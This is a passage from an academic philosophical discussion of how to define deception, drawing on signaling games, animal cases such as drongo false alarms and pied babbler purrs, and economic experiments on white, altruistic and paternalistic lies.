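Deception that doesn't benefit the sender is easiest to find among people. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) distinguish four types of lie by who gains and who loses. Artiga and Paternotte use matching names for deception in animals, and the table gives these names in brackets.

| | Receiver gains | Receiver loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sender gains | Pareto white lie (mutualistic) | Selfish black lie (selfish) |
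| Sender loses | Altruistic white lie (altruistic) | Spiteful black lie (spiteful) |

The sender-benefit clause excludes everything in the bottom row.

In Erat and Gneezy's *White Lies* experiment, the sender learned that a die had come up 2, then sent the receiver a message naming a number from 1 to 6 as the result. The receiver, who didn't know the result, then chose a number. In the version that tested Pareto white lies, both players got $20 if he chose 2 and $30 otherwise. Only the sender knew these payoffs, so she could earn them each an extra $10 by telling a lie that he believed. Even so, 35 percent of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people are averse to lying whatever its consequences. They also report that some participants would tell an altruistic white lie, one that "hurts them a bit but significantly helps others."

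In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg (2015) disputes the conclusion about Pareto white lies. A lie helps the players only if the receiver chooses the number in the message, and the instructions gave senders little reason to expect this. Some senders may even have thought that the receiver knew a wrong guess would pay more. If a sender expected the receiver to avoid the number she named, telling the truth was best for both of them. In another version of the paper, Vanberg repeats Erat and Gneezy's experiment and again finds that a significant share of senders told the truth. Questionnaire answers indicated that the vast majority of these senders had expected the receiver not to follow the message.

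Vanberg also designed two experiments. In one, with 36 participants, both players knew they would always get the same payoff, either 12 euros or 6. Only the sender knew whether a right or a wrong guess would earn the 12. A wrong guess paid more on 72 occasions. The sender lied on all 72, and on 67 of them she said she expected the receiver to follow her message. In the other experiment, which he ran first, the receiver could announce beforehand whether she would follow the message. On two occasions when a wrong guess paid more, the receiver announced that she wouldn't, and both times the sender told the truth.

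Vanberg's doubt also affects the altruistic lies, where a wrong guess costs the sender money. Suppose the correct number is 2, and the sender expects the receiver to avoid the number she names and pick one of the other five at random. If she truthfully says 2, he will guess wrong. If she lies, he has a one in five chance of picking 2, so lying is better for her. The same lie could therefore come from a generous sender who expected trust or a selfish one who expected distrust.

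People sometimes lie at their own expense. Artiga and Paternotte mention a film in which a dying man hides his illness and behaves obnoxiously, so that his death will affect his family and friends less. Their example of a spiteful lie is a damaging false rumor, told by someone who risks being seen as a gossip. Alempaki, Doğan and Saccardo (2018), in *Deception and reciprocity*, designed an experiment around such lies. One player divided money between herself and another, who could then lie to her. The lie benefited the liar in some cases and left both players worse off in others.

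The clause would cover the dying man if getting what he wants counted as a benefit, and the person who spreads the rumor if we assumed that they enjoy it. But if getting what you want is always a benefit, everyone who succeeds in deceiving on purpose benefits, and the clause no longer excludes any intentional lie. Fallis and Lewis don't defend the clause this way. They concede that the sender-receiver framework may be unable to capture human deception that doesn't benefit the sender in any way, but point out that people typically mislead others because they gain by it.

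This shows that the clause fits most human deception, but not that deception requires a benefit. These cases need not refute the argument from error, which applies only where there is no intention to mislead. But if we defend it this way, we need one account of deception for people and another for animals such as fireflies.

### Whose fitness has to increase

Artiga and Paternotte looked for real cases of spiteful, altruistic or mutualistic deception in animals and found none, so they constructed hypothetical ones. Their spiteful case is based on red fire ants, which sometimes kill queens that lack a particular gene. They imagine ants that mark a queen with the pheromone that normally signals an intruder, so that other workers kill her. The deceiver risks harm because the pheromone could leak, and the workers who respond lose a queen they are related to. Both sides lose, so the benefit clause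 seems to exclude the case, even though the workers killed their own queen because a signal falsely marked her as an intruder.

A trait that harms its bearer can still spread by *kin selection*, in which a gene becomes more common through its effects on relatives who are likely to carry it too. Artiga and Paternotte say that spiteful deception would have to evolve this way. Fallis and Lewis use kin selection to defend the requirement that the sender benefit. In another of the imagined cases, a false alarm saves the sender's relatives, and Fallis and Lewis say that the sender's genes benefit from misleading the receiver. They add that Skyrms clearly wants a notion of benefit broad enough to cover this.

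An animal's *classical fitness* is its own survival and reproduction. Its *inclusive fitness* also takes account of how its behavior affects the reproduction of its relatives, giving more weight to closer ones. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a behavior that costs an animal c and gives a relative b tends to spread if

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, for instance 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

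Suppose a drongo gives a false alarm and its brother takes the meerkat's food. The brother gains 5, as in the earlier examples, and the caller loses 1 in feeding time. The caller's classical fitness falls by 1, but its inclusive fitness rises by 1/2 × 5 − 1 = 1.5. If a cousin took the food instead, the caller's inclusive fitness would fall by about 0.4.

If benefit means classical fitness, the drongo's call isn't deceptive whether it feeds a brother or a cousin. If benefit means inclusive fitness, the call is deceptive when it feeds a brother but not when it feeds a cousin, although the meerkat loses the same meal in both cases. Fallis and Lewis could answer that kin selection wouldn't make drongos call for cousins, so we would need another explanation if one did. But if there were one, the call wouldn't be an accident, and it would be hard to say why it wasn't deceptive.

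Classical fitness is clearly the wrong measure of sender benefit for fire ants. The workers are sterile, so if a benefit had to mean more offspring, no worker could deceive anyone, even by tricking a rival colony out of its food.

Birch points out, however, that calculating inclusive fitness in signaling games without double-counting raises technical problems. Hamilton's rule is simplest when each animal's behavior makes a separate contribution to fitness. The brother's meal depends on the drongo's call and the meerkat's response together, so it isn't obvious how much of the meal to credit to the caller.

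The imagined ant also may not gain any inclusive fitness. The queen is its relative, so she carries copies of many of its genes, and those copies are lost when she dies. If the workers kill her for lacking one gene, as real fire ants do, that gene may gain because its carriers have one fewer competitor. The claim that "the sender's genes" benefit could then be true of one gene but false of most others. To count this as a benefit to the sender, Fallis and Lewis would have to say that an ant benefits whenever the gene behind its behavior does, which is very close to saying that it benefits whenever selection favors the behavior.

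### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by its history instead. They start from the idea of an *etiological function*, the effect of a trait that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is their function. A screwdriver has the function of driving screws because somebody made it for that purpose, and it has this function even if nobody ever uses it. On their definition, M is a deceptive state if and only if:

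1. M has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of causing a failure to acquire a particular piece of information
2. M leads to a misinformative state

Artiga and Paternotte speak of states because they think some deception doesn't involve signals. For example, some passion flowers mimic butterfly eggs, which deters butterflies whose larvae would eat the plants. They include the second condition because "deceive" implies success, so a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt. They don't commit to any theory of misinformation.

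The definition excludes error without mentioning payoffs. A monkey that gives an alarm because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others, but alarm calls exist because they have carried information about predators often enough. The definition also covers human lies, because a person's intention can give her words a function, just as a toolmaker's intention gives a screwdriver its function. A lie then deceives whoever believes it, regardless of who gains.

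One objection is that deception never lasts long enough to acquire a function, because receivers keep evolving better ways to detect it. Artiga and Paternotte answer that only recent history matters, and that a trait can have a function without spreading to the whole population. For instance, some male scorpion flies mimic females to get insects from other males, then offer those insects to real females. Most males don't do this, but the mimicry is still clearly an adaptation.

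Definitions based on a signal's function also explain why deceivers usually gain and their victims usually lose, even though they require neither outcome. False information tends to lead to bad decisions, and traits typically acquire functions through effects that help their bearers. Biologists can therefore still look for gains and losses to find deception.

In animals, though, the functional definition still implies that something benefited. Selection gives a trait the function of misinforming only if misinforming made the trait more common in the past, so it must have benefited the sender's ancestors, their relatives or, in the case of the ants, perhaps a single gene. But the definition no longer requires a benefit to the sender or a benefit on the present occasion.

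When the sender benefits matters even in ordinary cases. If a drongo gives a false alarm to get a meerkat's food and another bird reaches the food first, the drongo gains nothing. But drongos give false alarms because doing so has gotten them food in the past, so under the functional definition this alarm still deceives the meerkat.

The first predatory firefly to copy a mating flash is the opposite case. It gets a meal by misleading its prey, but the copied flash has no history of selection, so it isn't deceptive on the functional definition. Davis counts it as deceptive because the meal ensures that the trick will happen again. Artiga and Paternotte would probably accept that their definition excludes it. They discuss a mutation that suddenly makes many animals misuse a signal, and compare it to a collective error because the mutation's effect didn't cause it to spread. Even so, it seems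 odd to say that the first male killed this way wasn't deceived but later ones were.

A human lie, by contrast, requires no benefit to the sender, past or present, because the intention to deceive is enough. "Function" therefore refers to what someone intended in the case of lies and to what selection favored in the case of evolved signals. Artiga and Paternotte's definition covers both lies and firefly flashes, but it still relies on intention to explain why a lie isn't an error. A hunter's decoy duck combines features of both cases. Its function is to mislead ducks, which benefits the hunter who made it but not the decoy itself.

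Birch objects that the definition includes too much. The monkeys' single alarm for leopards and eagles always raises the probability of a predator that isn't there, so it puts the listener in a misinformative state in Skyrms's sense. Selection has also favored the alarm for putting listeners in that state. Artiga and Paternotte could answer by adopting an accuracy-based notion of misinformation, on which the alarm doesn't mislead anyone. They could also require that selection favor the state *because* it is misinformative. The alarm helps the monkeys because it warns them that a predator is near, and it would help more if it also indicated which one.

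The second condition also excludes some cases that the first was meant to cover. The first mentions a failure to acquire information because Artiga and Paternotte want to include animals that find food and keep quiet about it. But unless the others take silence as a sign that there is no food, keeping quiet leaves them as well informed as before. The second condition then isn't met, so the silence doesn't count as deception.

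### Being part of a strategy

Birch also rejects the requirement that the sender benefit, calling it "too heavy-handed." He thinks deception differs from an accident because the sender signals as part of a *strategy*, a pattern of behavior of the form "in context C, do B" that one generation can pass on to the next through genes or learning. An example is "when another animal has food, give an alarm." A strategy in this sense need not benefit the animal that follows it.

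But a signal can be part of a strategy and still be an error. The nervous drongo follows the rule "when you see a pigeon, give an alarm," and if its nervousness is inherited, it can pass the rule on to its young.

Birch excludes cases like this with a further condition, meant to rule out mere by-products. Selection must have maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's response in that kind of situation. The drongo gains nothing from its alarms at pigeons, so if selection maintains its habit of calling at anything hawk-like, that is presumably because the habit also produces alarms at hawks. Birch says that his condition amounts to making the receiver's response part of the strategy's function, though he avoids the word because not everyone accepts such theories of function. He still requires that somebody gained from the response, but it need not have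 been the sender.

### Gaining by misleading

A definition that requires the sender to benefit also has to specify the source of the benefit. Fallis and Lewis sometimes require the sender to benefit from *sending a misleading signal* and sometimes from *misleading the receiver*, which is a different requirement. Suppose drongos learned to give alarm calls in long grass because the noise startled moths into the air, where the birds could catch them. Any meerkat nearby would run from a hawk that wasn't there. The drongo would benefit from sending a misleading signal, and the benefit would explain why it kept calling. But misleading the meerkat would be a side effect, because the drongo would catch just as many moths with no meerkat around.

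The choice of baseline affects whether we notice that the drongo gains nothing by misleading the meerkat. Compared with staying silent, the drongo gains a moth by calling. But if it called and the meerkat knew there was no hawk, the drongo would still catch the same moth. Here Skyrms's full-knowledge comparison works better than the honest-signal one.

The stricter wording also excludes one of Fallis and Lewis's own examples, the amphibious female who says "terrestrial" at equilibrium in the first mating game. She doesn't qualify because she gains from the male's uncertainty, not from misleading him.

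Krstić includes the stricter requirement in his account of human deception, but uses it to explain deception instead of defining it. He distinguishes the result of a behavior from its function. On his account, M is deceptive if:

1. F is the (beneficial) result of M
2. M produces F by misleading
3. M has the function of misleading
4. M contributes to misleading someone, partly because it has this function

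Conditions 3 and 4 make M deceptive, while conditions 1 and 2 explain why people normally deceive. Suppose a swindler writes to say that a distant uncle has left you a fortune, and asks for $10 to transfer it. If you don't believe him but send the money out of pity, he gets the $10 without deceiving you. If you believe him but don't have $10, he has deceived you and gained nothing. Similarly, a hog-nosed snake that plays dead to deter predators may mislead an animal that was never going to attack it. Krstić counts this as deception because the function of playing dead is to mislead.

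Krstić takes his theory of functions from Justin Garson, who holds that a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it multiply or persist. So although the snake gains nothing from misleading this animal, earlier snakes must have gained from misleading other animals.

Krstić's main point is that people, too, can deceive without intending to. A predatory firefly flashes because this brings her prey, which come only because the flash misleads them. He thinks women in Renaissance Venice were similar when they used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils. People's pupils widen when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and on his account the women looked more attractive because they seemed aroused. They couldn't have known this and wanted only to look beautiful. He calls such behavior *deceptive* and reserves *deceitful* for behavior meant to mislead.

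Whether this was deception depends on why large pupils attract people. Krstić cites evidence that men prefer large pupils in women, but calls it only plausible that they do so because the preference helps them notice an interested partner. If men simply like large pupils, as the women assumed, belladonna made the women more attractive without creating a false impression. The women benefited either way, so a clause that requires only a benefit to the sender can't settle whether they deceived anyone.

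## Misinformation that leaves the receiver better off

Misleading signals usually harm the receiver, who may miss out on a meal or a better mate. But if a student asks whether his essay is the worst in the class, a kind teacher will probably say no even if it is, and the student may be better off for it. The example comes from Birch, who wanted to know whether other animals ever do anything similar.

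A receiver can gain from misinformation in at least four ways. Without it, he might have done something worse. He may not know how to use the truth well. The sender may have no signal for the truth. Or the false belief may benefit him regardless of what he then does.

### When no signal would have been worse

The male in the first mating game is an example of a receiver who gains because he would otherwise have guessed wrong. This happens at the equilibrium that Fallis and Lewis use to show that deception can last, where terrestrial and amphibious females each claim to be the other type 2/9 of the time and the male goes to the beach either way. Fallis and Lewis discuss the amphibious female who says "terrestrial", but the opposite lie, a terrestrial female saying "amphibious", affects the male quite differently.

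When a terrestrial female signals "amphibious", the probability that she is terrestrial falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the probability that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 7/9. The signal correctly rules out an aquatic female, but the male's inaccuracy still rises, from 1.58 to 2.17 on the logarithmic measure and from 0.67 to 1.21 on the Brier measure. She has misled him, but he benefits from the signal.

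| | Male's payoff | With no signal | With full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female says "amphibious" | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Amphibious female says "terrestrial" | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Without a signal he would go to the water, so the first lie gains him 8 and the second costs him 2.

It's doubtful, though, that he gains by being misled. Suppose he learned the same things in two steps. If he first learned only that the female wasn't aquatic, he would think the other two types equally likely and choose the beach. If he then heard her say "amphibious", the expected payoff of the water would rise to 7.8, but he would still choose the beach, which is worth 8. All of his gain comes from the first step, which is true, while the false second step only brings him close to a mistake. If terrestrial females told this lie less than 7/36 of the time instead of 2/9, he would go to the water when he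 heard "amphibious", and would get nothing.

With only two states, a receiver who makes the best response can never gain from misinformation compared with no signal. Any act that is better in the true state than the one he would choose without a signal must be worse in the false state, or he would already choose it. A misleading signal makes the false state more probable, which gives him even more reason to reject that act. So a meerkat that makes the best response never gains from a drongo's false alarm.

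With three or more states, a signal can misinform the receiver about one thing while informing him about another, and the false part can even be the part that helps him. In Sobel's weather example, a false report that it might snow persuades the receiver to wear a coat, which he turns out to need for the rain.

### When the receiver would respond badly to the truth

Pied babblers in the Kalahari live in family groups where all the adults help feed the young. Adults give a soft "purr" call when they bring food, and the nestlings learn to beg when they hear it. Birch says this call is the only persuasive example he has found of an animal deceiving another in a way that benefits the deceived animal.

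Most purrs are honest. In *Recruitment Calling*, Radford and Ridley (2006) watched 48 adults in 12 groups. Adults foraging alone purred only at food that was plentiful and easy to share, such as a termite nest, and mostly when the group included fledglings that had begun to feed themselves but were still poor at it. In a playback experiment with ten groups, a bird approached the loudspeaker in eight of ten trials when it played a purr, but in two of ten when it played an ordinary contact call from the same caller. Fledglings that responded to a real purr found food faster than they had in their previous patches.

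Adults also purr when they have no food to offer. According to Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, the adults seem to do this to get fledglings to move, for example away from predators. The fledglings benefit from approaching even though they get nothing to eat. Birch adds that adults do this especially on the day the young leave the nest, and that some of these calls come in the minutes after an alarm and draw the fledglings away from where the predator was.

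Raihani and Ridley played the young birds purrs recorded during feeds and purrs recorded when there was no food. The young responded to both in the same way, which suggested that they expected food each time. Birch also cites a finding that nestlings are more likely to beg at a purr if they haven't eaten recently, and a 2008 experiment by the same two researchers in which nestlings learned to associate purrs with food faster when they heard a recorded purr every time an adult brought food.

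These experiments are good evidence that the call is associated with food and that the young don't distinguish honest purrs from foodless ones. They leave some doubt about whether a fledgling expects food when it hears the call, because a bird that had merely learned to approach purring adults would also treat the two kinds of purr alike. If hungry fledglings approached more readily than well-fed ones, that would be evidence that they expect food, but the evidence about hunger that Birch cites comes from nestlings.

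Foodless purrs may also be rare. In *Element repetition rates encode functionally distinct information*, Engesser, Ridley and Townsend (2017) observed 40 purring events. In 39 of them another bird approached the caller, and in 37 of those it got food. In the remaining event, the caller led its group to a new foraging site. Birch mentions purrs that get fledglings to follow adults between sites, but Engesser and colleagues found that babblers usually prepare for such moves with a different call, the "cluck", which consists of two or three of the sounds that a purr repeats 5 to 38 times. If about 95 percent of purrs lead to food, a fledgling has good reason to keep answering them.

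Birch argues that the purr after an alarm meets his definition of deception. He defines a deceptive signal as one that gets the receiver to do something because doing it is beneficial in a different situation, one that the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint. A fledgling approaches a purring adult because doing so has brought it food, not because it has learned anything about predators. The adults' behavior is also systematic, since they first train the young to respond to the call and later use it without food. Birch thinks it reasonable to suppose that selection has maintained this pattern because it helps fledglings escape.

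Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test might give a different answer. A signal raises the probability of any situation in which it is more common than usual. If adults purr more often after alarms than average, a purr makes both a predator and food more probable. The fledgling's probability for the true state would then rise, and the call wouldn't mislead it on the logarithmic measure.

To count as altruistic and not just cooperative, the deception must also leave the adult worse off. Birch sets parents aside, because a parent that saves its chick increases its own reproductive success. He points out that when other adults call, a predator might hear the purr and attack them. This can't happen often, or the calls wouldn't help the fledglings. But he thinks even a small risk would probably leave the caller worse off overall, because it gets no apparent benefit from calling.

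Radford and Ridley suggest, however, that adults who help fledglings find food might gain from living in a larger group, which may be safer from predators and do better in contests with its neighbors. Saving a fledgling's life would also make the group larger. The known drawbacks for the adult concern ordinary purrs. Adults stayed at a food patch for about 99 seconds when another bird joined them and 140 seconds when they remained alone, which suggests that the food ran out sooner when it was shared. In the 2008 study, adults that purred a lot also gained less weight. Neither result shows how dangerous it is to purr after an alarm, and Birch concludes that the deception is certainly cooperative but only possibly altruistic.

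The false call is useful because the honest one doesn't work. The fledglings have already heard an alarm, but they haven't yet learned to respond to it as adults do. This can't happen to a receiver who makes the best response to every signal, as the males in the mating games do. The receivers in Erat and Gneezy's experiment were more like the fledglings, because they didn't know that a wrong guess would pay more.

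### When there is no signal for the truth

Artiga and Paternotte imagine animals that have alarm calls for some predators but not for one that is very hard to detect. A mutation then lets a few detect it, and they warn the others with an existing alarm. The others flee in a way that suits a different danger, which isn't ideal but is better than anything else they might do. Calling also makes the caller easier for the predator to find. Artiga and Paternotte count this as altruistic deception that kin selection could favor.

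Suppose the existing alarm is for leopards and the elusive predator is a snake. Each is nearby a tenth of the time, and they are never both nearby at once. The listener's payoffs are as follows.

| | Feed | Climb a tree | Stand up and look around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Snake | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Without an alarm, the listener does best to go on feeding. When the first mutant calls at a snake, the listener has heard this alarm only for leopards, so the alarm lowers the probability of a snake from 1/10 to almost nothing. The listener climbs a tree and gets a payoff of 6. It would have got 0 if it had heard nothing, and 10 if it had known about the snake.

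One objection is that the alarm's meaning has changed from "leopard" to "leopard or snake". Artiga and Paternotte reply that this new meaning is less plausible because climbing isn't adapted to snakes and is only better than standing still. They add that even with the new meaning, a signal that covers two states requiring different acts is misinformation on Skyrms's account.

Neither reply is very convincing. The monkeys that hide in a thicket from both leopards and eagles are also accepting a compromise, and their alarm is still about both predators. On Skyrms's account, that alarm is also misinformation, which is one of the account's problems.

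The objection becomes true only over time, though. Suppose the new ability spreads until the animals call at every leopard and at a proportion f of snakes. Because the two predators are equally common, the probability of a snake given a call is f / (1 + f). The call misleads a listener about a snake until f reaches 1/9 on the logarithmic measure, or roughly 1/6 on the Brier measure. When the animals call at every snake, a leopard and a snake are equally likely given a call, and the call is no more misleading than the monkeys' alarm. Climbing is the best response throughout, so a biologist could not detect the change by watching only the listeners.

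### When the belief itself does the good

The teacher who reassures a student may not be trying to change what the student does, and the benefit may come from what the student believes. Fallis and Lewis mention white lies that save someone from upsetting news, where the benefit may also come from what the person believes, or from what they don't find out. A placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, is a similar case if the patient feels better because he expects it to work.

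Standard sender-receiver games can't represent such benefits, because payoffs depend only on the state and the act, and on the message if it is costly. Suppose the student's essay is the worst in the class, and he goes home and has dinner whether or not the teacher tells him so. The state and the act are the same in both cases, so his payoff must be the same, even if he would enjoy his dinner more if she lied.

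Making the student's payoff depend on her message doesn't help, because "No, it isn't" would then be worth as much to a student who knew she said it to everyone as to one who trusted her.

If we instead treated feeling relieved as one of the receiver's acts, the student would have no need of the lie. Receivers in these games choose the best act available, so he would choose to feel relieved whatever his teacher told him. If he can feel relieved only when he thinks he has reason to, then he can't make the best response to the truth, and his case is like the fledgling's.

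A better solution is to let the receiver's payoff also depend on his probabilities. We can write it as Receiver(a, s, p), where p is the probability distribution he has after the signal. Suppose that half the students who ask this question did write the worst essay in their class, and that worry lowers a student's payoff by 6 times the probability he assigns to having written it. Before he asks, worry lowers his payoff by 3. The teacher says "no" to every student whose essay isn't the worst and to half of those whose essays are. After a "no", the probability that his essay is the worst is 1/3, so worry lowers his payoff by 2. If she had told the truth to a student she lies to, worry would have lowered his payoff by 6. His payoff is therefore 4 higher than if she had been honest, and 1 higher than if he had never asked.

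This leaves the students with better essays worse off. They hear the same "no" and don't fully believe it, so they also lose 2 to worry, whereas an honest teacher would have reassured them. There are twice as many of them as there are students she lies to, and each loses half as much as each of those students gains. The average loss from worry is 3, the same as if she always told the truth or always said "no".

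Whatever the numbers, if a receiver knows how often the sender lies, his probabilities after her signals must average out to his prior probabilities. So if his feelings are proportional to those probabilities, lying can't raise the average comfort of receivers in his position. Lying can raise it if they trust the sender more than they should. Lying can also leave them more comfortable on average than honesty would if certainty hurts much more than a strong suspicion.

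The student's later acts still matter. If the truth would have led him to rewrite his essay, and the rewrite would have been worth more than 4 to him, the lie has left him worse off.

### How the gains depend on the baseline

The next table compares how well the receiver does in each case with how well it would do with full knowledge, no signal or an honest signal. The babbler case has no numerical payoffs, so the table assumes only that approaching the adult is a fledgling's best option.

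| Misinformation | Full knowledge | No signal | Honest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female says "amphibious" | Loses 2 | Gains 8 | No difference |
| Adult babbler purrs after an alarm | No difference | Gains | Gains |
| Animal gives the leopard alarm for a snake | Loses 4 | Gains 6 | None available |
| Teacher falsely reassures a student who can't change his essay | Gains 4 | Gains 1 | Gains 4 |

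All four receivers gain compared with no signal. Compared with full knowledge, only the student gains, and only because his payoff depends on what he believes. The fledgling can at best break even, because this baseline assumes that a fully informed receiver also knows what to do. A real fledgling that knew about the predator might stay where it was, and compared with that outcome, the false purr would count as a gain.

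The honest-signal baseline allows for this because it uses the receiver's actual response. The fledgling does better than if it had heard only the alarm. The male gets 8 whether the terrestrial female lies or tells the truth, since he goes to the beach either way. The snake case has no honest signal to compare with unless we count silence, which would have left the listener feeding.

### Why such cases seem to be rare in nature

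Biologists may have missed some cases because definitions that require harm discourage them from looking. Birch suspects that those who do find a case may not call it deception, and notes that Raihani and Ridley never use the word "deception" in print for the foodless purr. Artiga and Paternotte add that exceptions to the usual pattern of gains and losses are harder to spot.

But Birch also thinks it plausible that the cases really are rare. For any signal to be useful, the sender must know something about the world that the receiver doesn't. To deceive him for his own good, she must also know better than he does how he should respond. An animal can "know" this without thinking if selection or learning has shaped its signaling in that situation through the effects on receivers. But the same situation must not have shaped the receivers' response, because deception requires them to be responding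 for some other reason. The sender and receiver must also share enough interests for the sender to help at all.

The snake alarm shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. When the first animal uses it, selection has not yet favored the behavior. By the time selection has favored calling at snakes because listeners survive by climbing, it has presumably also favored listeners that climb. Snakes are then part of the reason listeners respond, so the alarm isn't deceptive on Birch's definition and may never have been.

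The terrestrial female who says "amphibious" doesn't need to know anything about the male's interests, so this argument gives no reason to think that cases like hers are rare. They wouldn't be deception under Birch's definition, however, because the male goes to the beach partly for what he gets there with terrestrial females.

Sender and receiver can differ in experience for much longer when adults deal with young that are still learning. Birch suggests looking for more examples in these interactions, and finds it hard to imagine any elsewhere. A fledgling babbler will eventually learn to respond to alarms, but by then there may be a new brood that knows only about purrs.

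## Paternalistic lies and who judges the receiver's good

A fledgling that escapes a predator is better off, and we can judge this without knowing its preferences. It is harder to judge whether an adult benefits from a lie told for his own good, because he and the liar may disagree about what is good for him.

Suppose a patient has about three months to live, and his doctor, wanting to spare him distress, tells him he may well have another year. We can compare this with what would have happened if she had told him the truth, but we still have to decide how to measure his payoff in each case, and there are at least four ways to do it.

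When he first fell ill, the patient told his doctor that he always wanted the truth. The lie leaves him worse off if we judge by what he *says he wants*. But he may have been stating a general rule without thinking about a case like this one. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) points out that people endorse honesty as a policy but tend to justify particular lies that they think prevent harm.

His *choices* suggest instead that he prefers not to hear the truth. At every appointment the doctor offers to go through his scans, and he changes the subject. But this doesn't show that he prefers to hear something false, since she could have said nothing.

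We could also ask what the patient *would want if informed*. He has put off visiting his daughter abroad until the spring because he assumes he has time. If he knew he wouldn't be well enough to travel by then, he would want to go now. This measure is awkward to apply to information itself, because a patient who already knows the facts can no longer choose not to know them. We have to ask him beforehand, when he doesn't know what he would be missing, or afterwards, when he can only say whether he is glad he was told.

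Finally, his *welfare* is how well his life actually goes. Suppose the truth would have left him in despair, while the lie gives him three calm months, and his daughter comes to see him anyway. The lie may then have been good for him. He might still have wanted the truth even if he had foreseen all this, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them.

| Measure of the patient's good | What it depends on here | Is he worse off than with the truth? |
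|---|---|---|
| What he says he wants | He asked for the truth | Yes |
| What he chooses | He avoids the subject | No |
| What he would want if informed | He would visit his daughter now | Yes |
| What serves his welfare | He is calm instead of in despair | No |

The answers depend on the details of the story. If he had nobody to visit, he might be glad in hindsight that she hadn't told him. If he felt himself getting weaker and lay awake wondering why, the lie might harm his welfare.

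Biological fitness avoids these disagreements because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A male firefly loses fitness when a predator eats him, whatever he wanted. But fitness is a poor measure of a person's good. If the patient won't have any more children, the lie may make no difference to his fitness. And someone who secretly replaces a woman's contraceptive pills with dummies may increase her fitness, even though she would have good reason to say the deception harmed her.

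### Lies that plainly pay the receiver

An experimenter can choose payoffs on which the four measures should agree, such as a dollar rather than nothing. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) did this in *Prosocial lies*, using a coin that had landed on heads. If the receiver guessed correctly, the sender got $2 and he got nothing. If he guessed wrong, the sender got $1.75 and he got $1. Only the sender knew the result and the payoffs, so she could give up 25 cents to earn him a dollar by telling him the coin had landed on tails. Levine and Schweitzer told senders in the instructions that most receivers follow the message, which addresses Vanberg's objection to the earlier die experiment. In the first study, 89 percent of receivers did.

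The 121 participants in that study were all receivers. After guessing, they learned the payoffs and whether the sender had lied. They could then keep a dollar or pass it to the same sender. If they passed it, it became $3, and the sender could return half or keep it all. Of those who had heard the altruistic lie, 56 percent passed the dollar, compared with 32 percent of those who had heard the truth. The receivers might just have been returning a favor, so another 257 people played a similar trust game with a sender who had lied or told the truth to somebody else. The liars were still trusted more often, at a rate of 39 percent compared with 21 percent for the honest senders. In a third study, with 293 participants, the lie cost the sender nothing or earned her 25 cents, and 63 percent trusted the liars while 37 percent trusted the honest senders.

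But in all these games, telling the truth probably cost the receiver a dollar, and participants may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the honesty. Levine and Schweitzer tested this by varying the sender's intentions separately from whether she lied, and found that the intentions mattered a great deal while lying had no effect of its own. Their earlier paper, *Are liars ethical?* (2014), found that people judge some lies to be more ethical than the truth.

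Trusting someone to be generous is different from believing what she says. In another game, which measured whether people would rely on what a sender told them, well-meant lies reduced trust. Emma Levine explains that if someone lies to protect her from unnecessary harm, she may trust that person to help her again but will be less likely to believe them. A patient who discovers that his doctor lied might think she is kind but not believe her the next time she gives him good news.

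### Lies that depend on a guess

*Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) defines a *paternalistic lie* as one that is meant to benefit the person lied to but requires the liar to make assumptions about that person's best interests. It contrasts this with an *unequivocal prosocial lie*, which both people know to be in the deceived person's interests. Most lies fall between these extremes. When 90 people each gave an example of a well-meant lie, 36 percent said that the liar in their example had only assumed it was for the best.

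Lupoli's dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), reprints the paper, which reports seven experiments with 2,260 participants. The first five again used a coin toss, but the sender now had nothing to gain from either message. In some versions, the receiver got two lottery tickets instead of one if he believed a lie. In others, he got a different prize for believing it, which people in pilot studies had liked about as much as the prize he would have got if told the truth. Receivers then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

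| What the lie changed | After the truth | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets for a gamble instead of one | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| An even chance of $1 or a one-in-four chance of $2.25 | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A chance of a McDonald's or a Whole Foods gift card | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| Two tickets for a cash prize instead of one | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| A chance of $10 today or of $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |

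Paternalistic lies clearly lowered the ratings. The evidence that unequivocal lies raised them is weaker, since the first increase was only marginally significant and the second wasn't significant.

The honest senders had influenced the receivers' prizes just as much as the liars had, and Lupoli and colleagues swapped the prizes so that lies led to each one equally often. Yet in the cash experiment, receivers of paternalistic lies agreed more strongly than receivers of honest messages that the sender had violated their autonomy, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Unequivocal lies did not have this effect. Receivers of paternalistic lies also doubted that the sender had been trying to act in their best interest. They may have been too suspicious, because in a pilot study, the 44 of 148 senders who chose to lie agreed, on average, that they had picked the message they thought best for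 the receiver.

In the fourth experiment, 223 people said in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. The sender's message then determined which of these they had a chance to win, and they did not have to guess anything. Their average satisfaction with the outcome was 5.49 if the sender had been honest and 4.65 if she had lied. The lie reduced satisfaction about as much for people who got the option they had said they preferred as for those who did not. This reduction was about three-fifths as large as the 1.37-point reduction from getting the less preferred option.

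Liars gained little by explaining that they meant well. In an experiment with 528 people, some senders added the message "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Participants could take money from a $10 bonus that the sender might win, and on average they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. The explanation raised the liars' moral ratings from 4.31 to 4.74 but didn't reduce the amount participants took from them.

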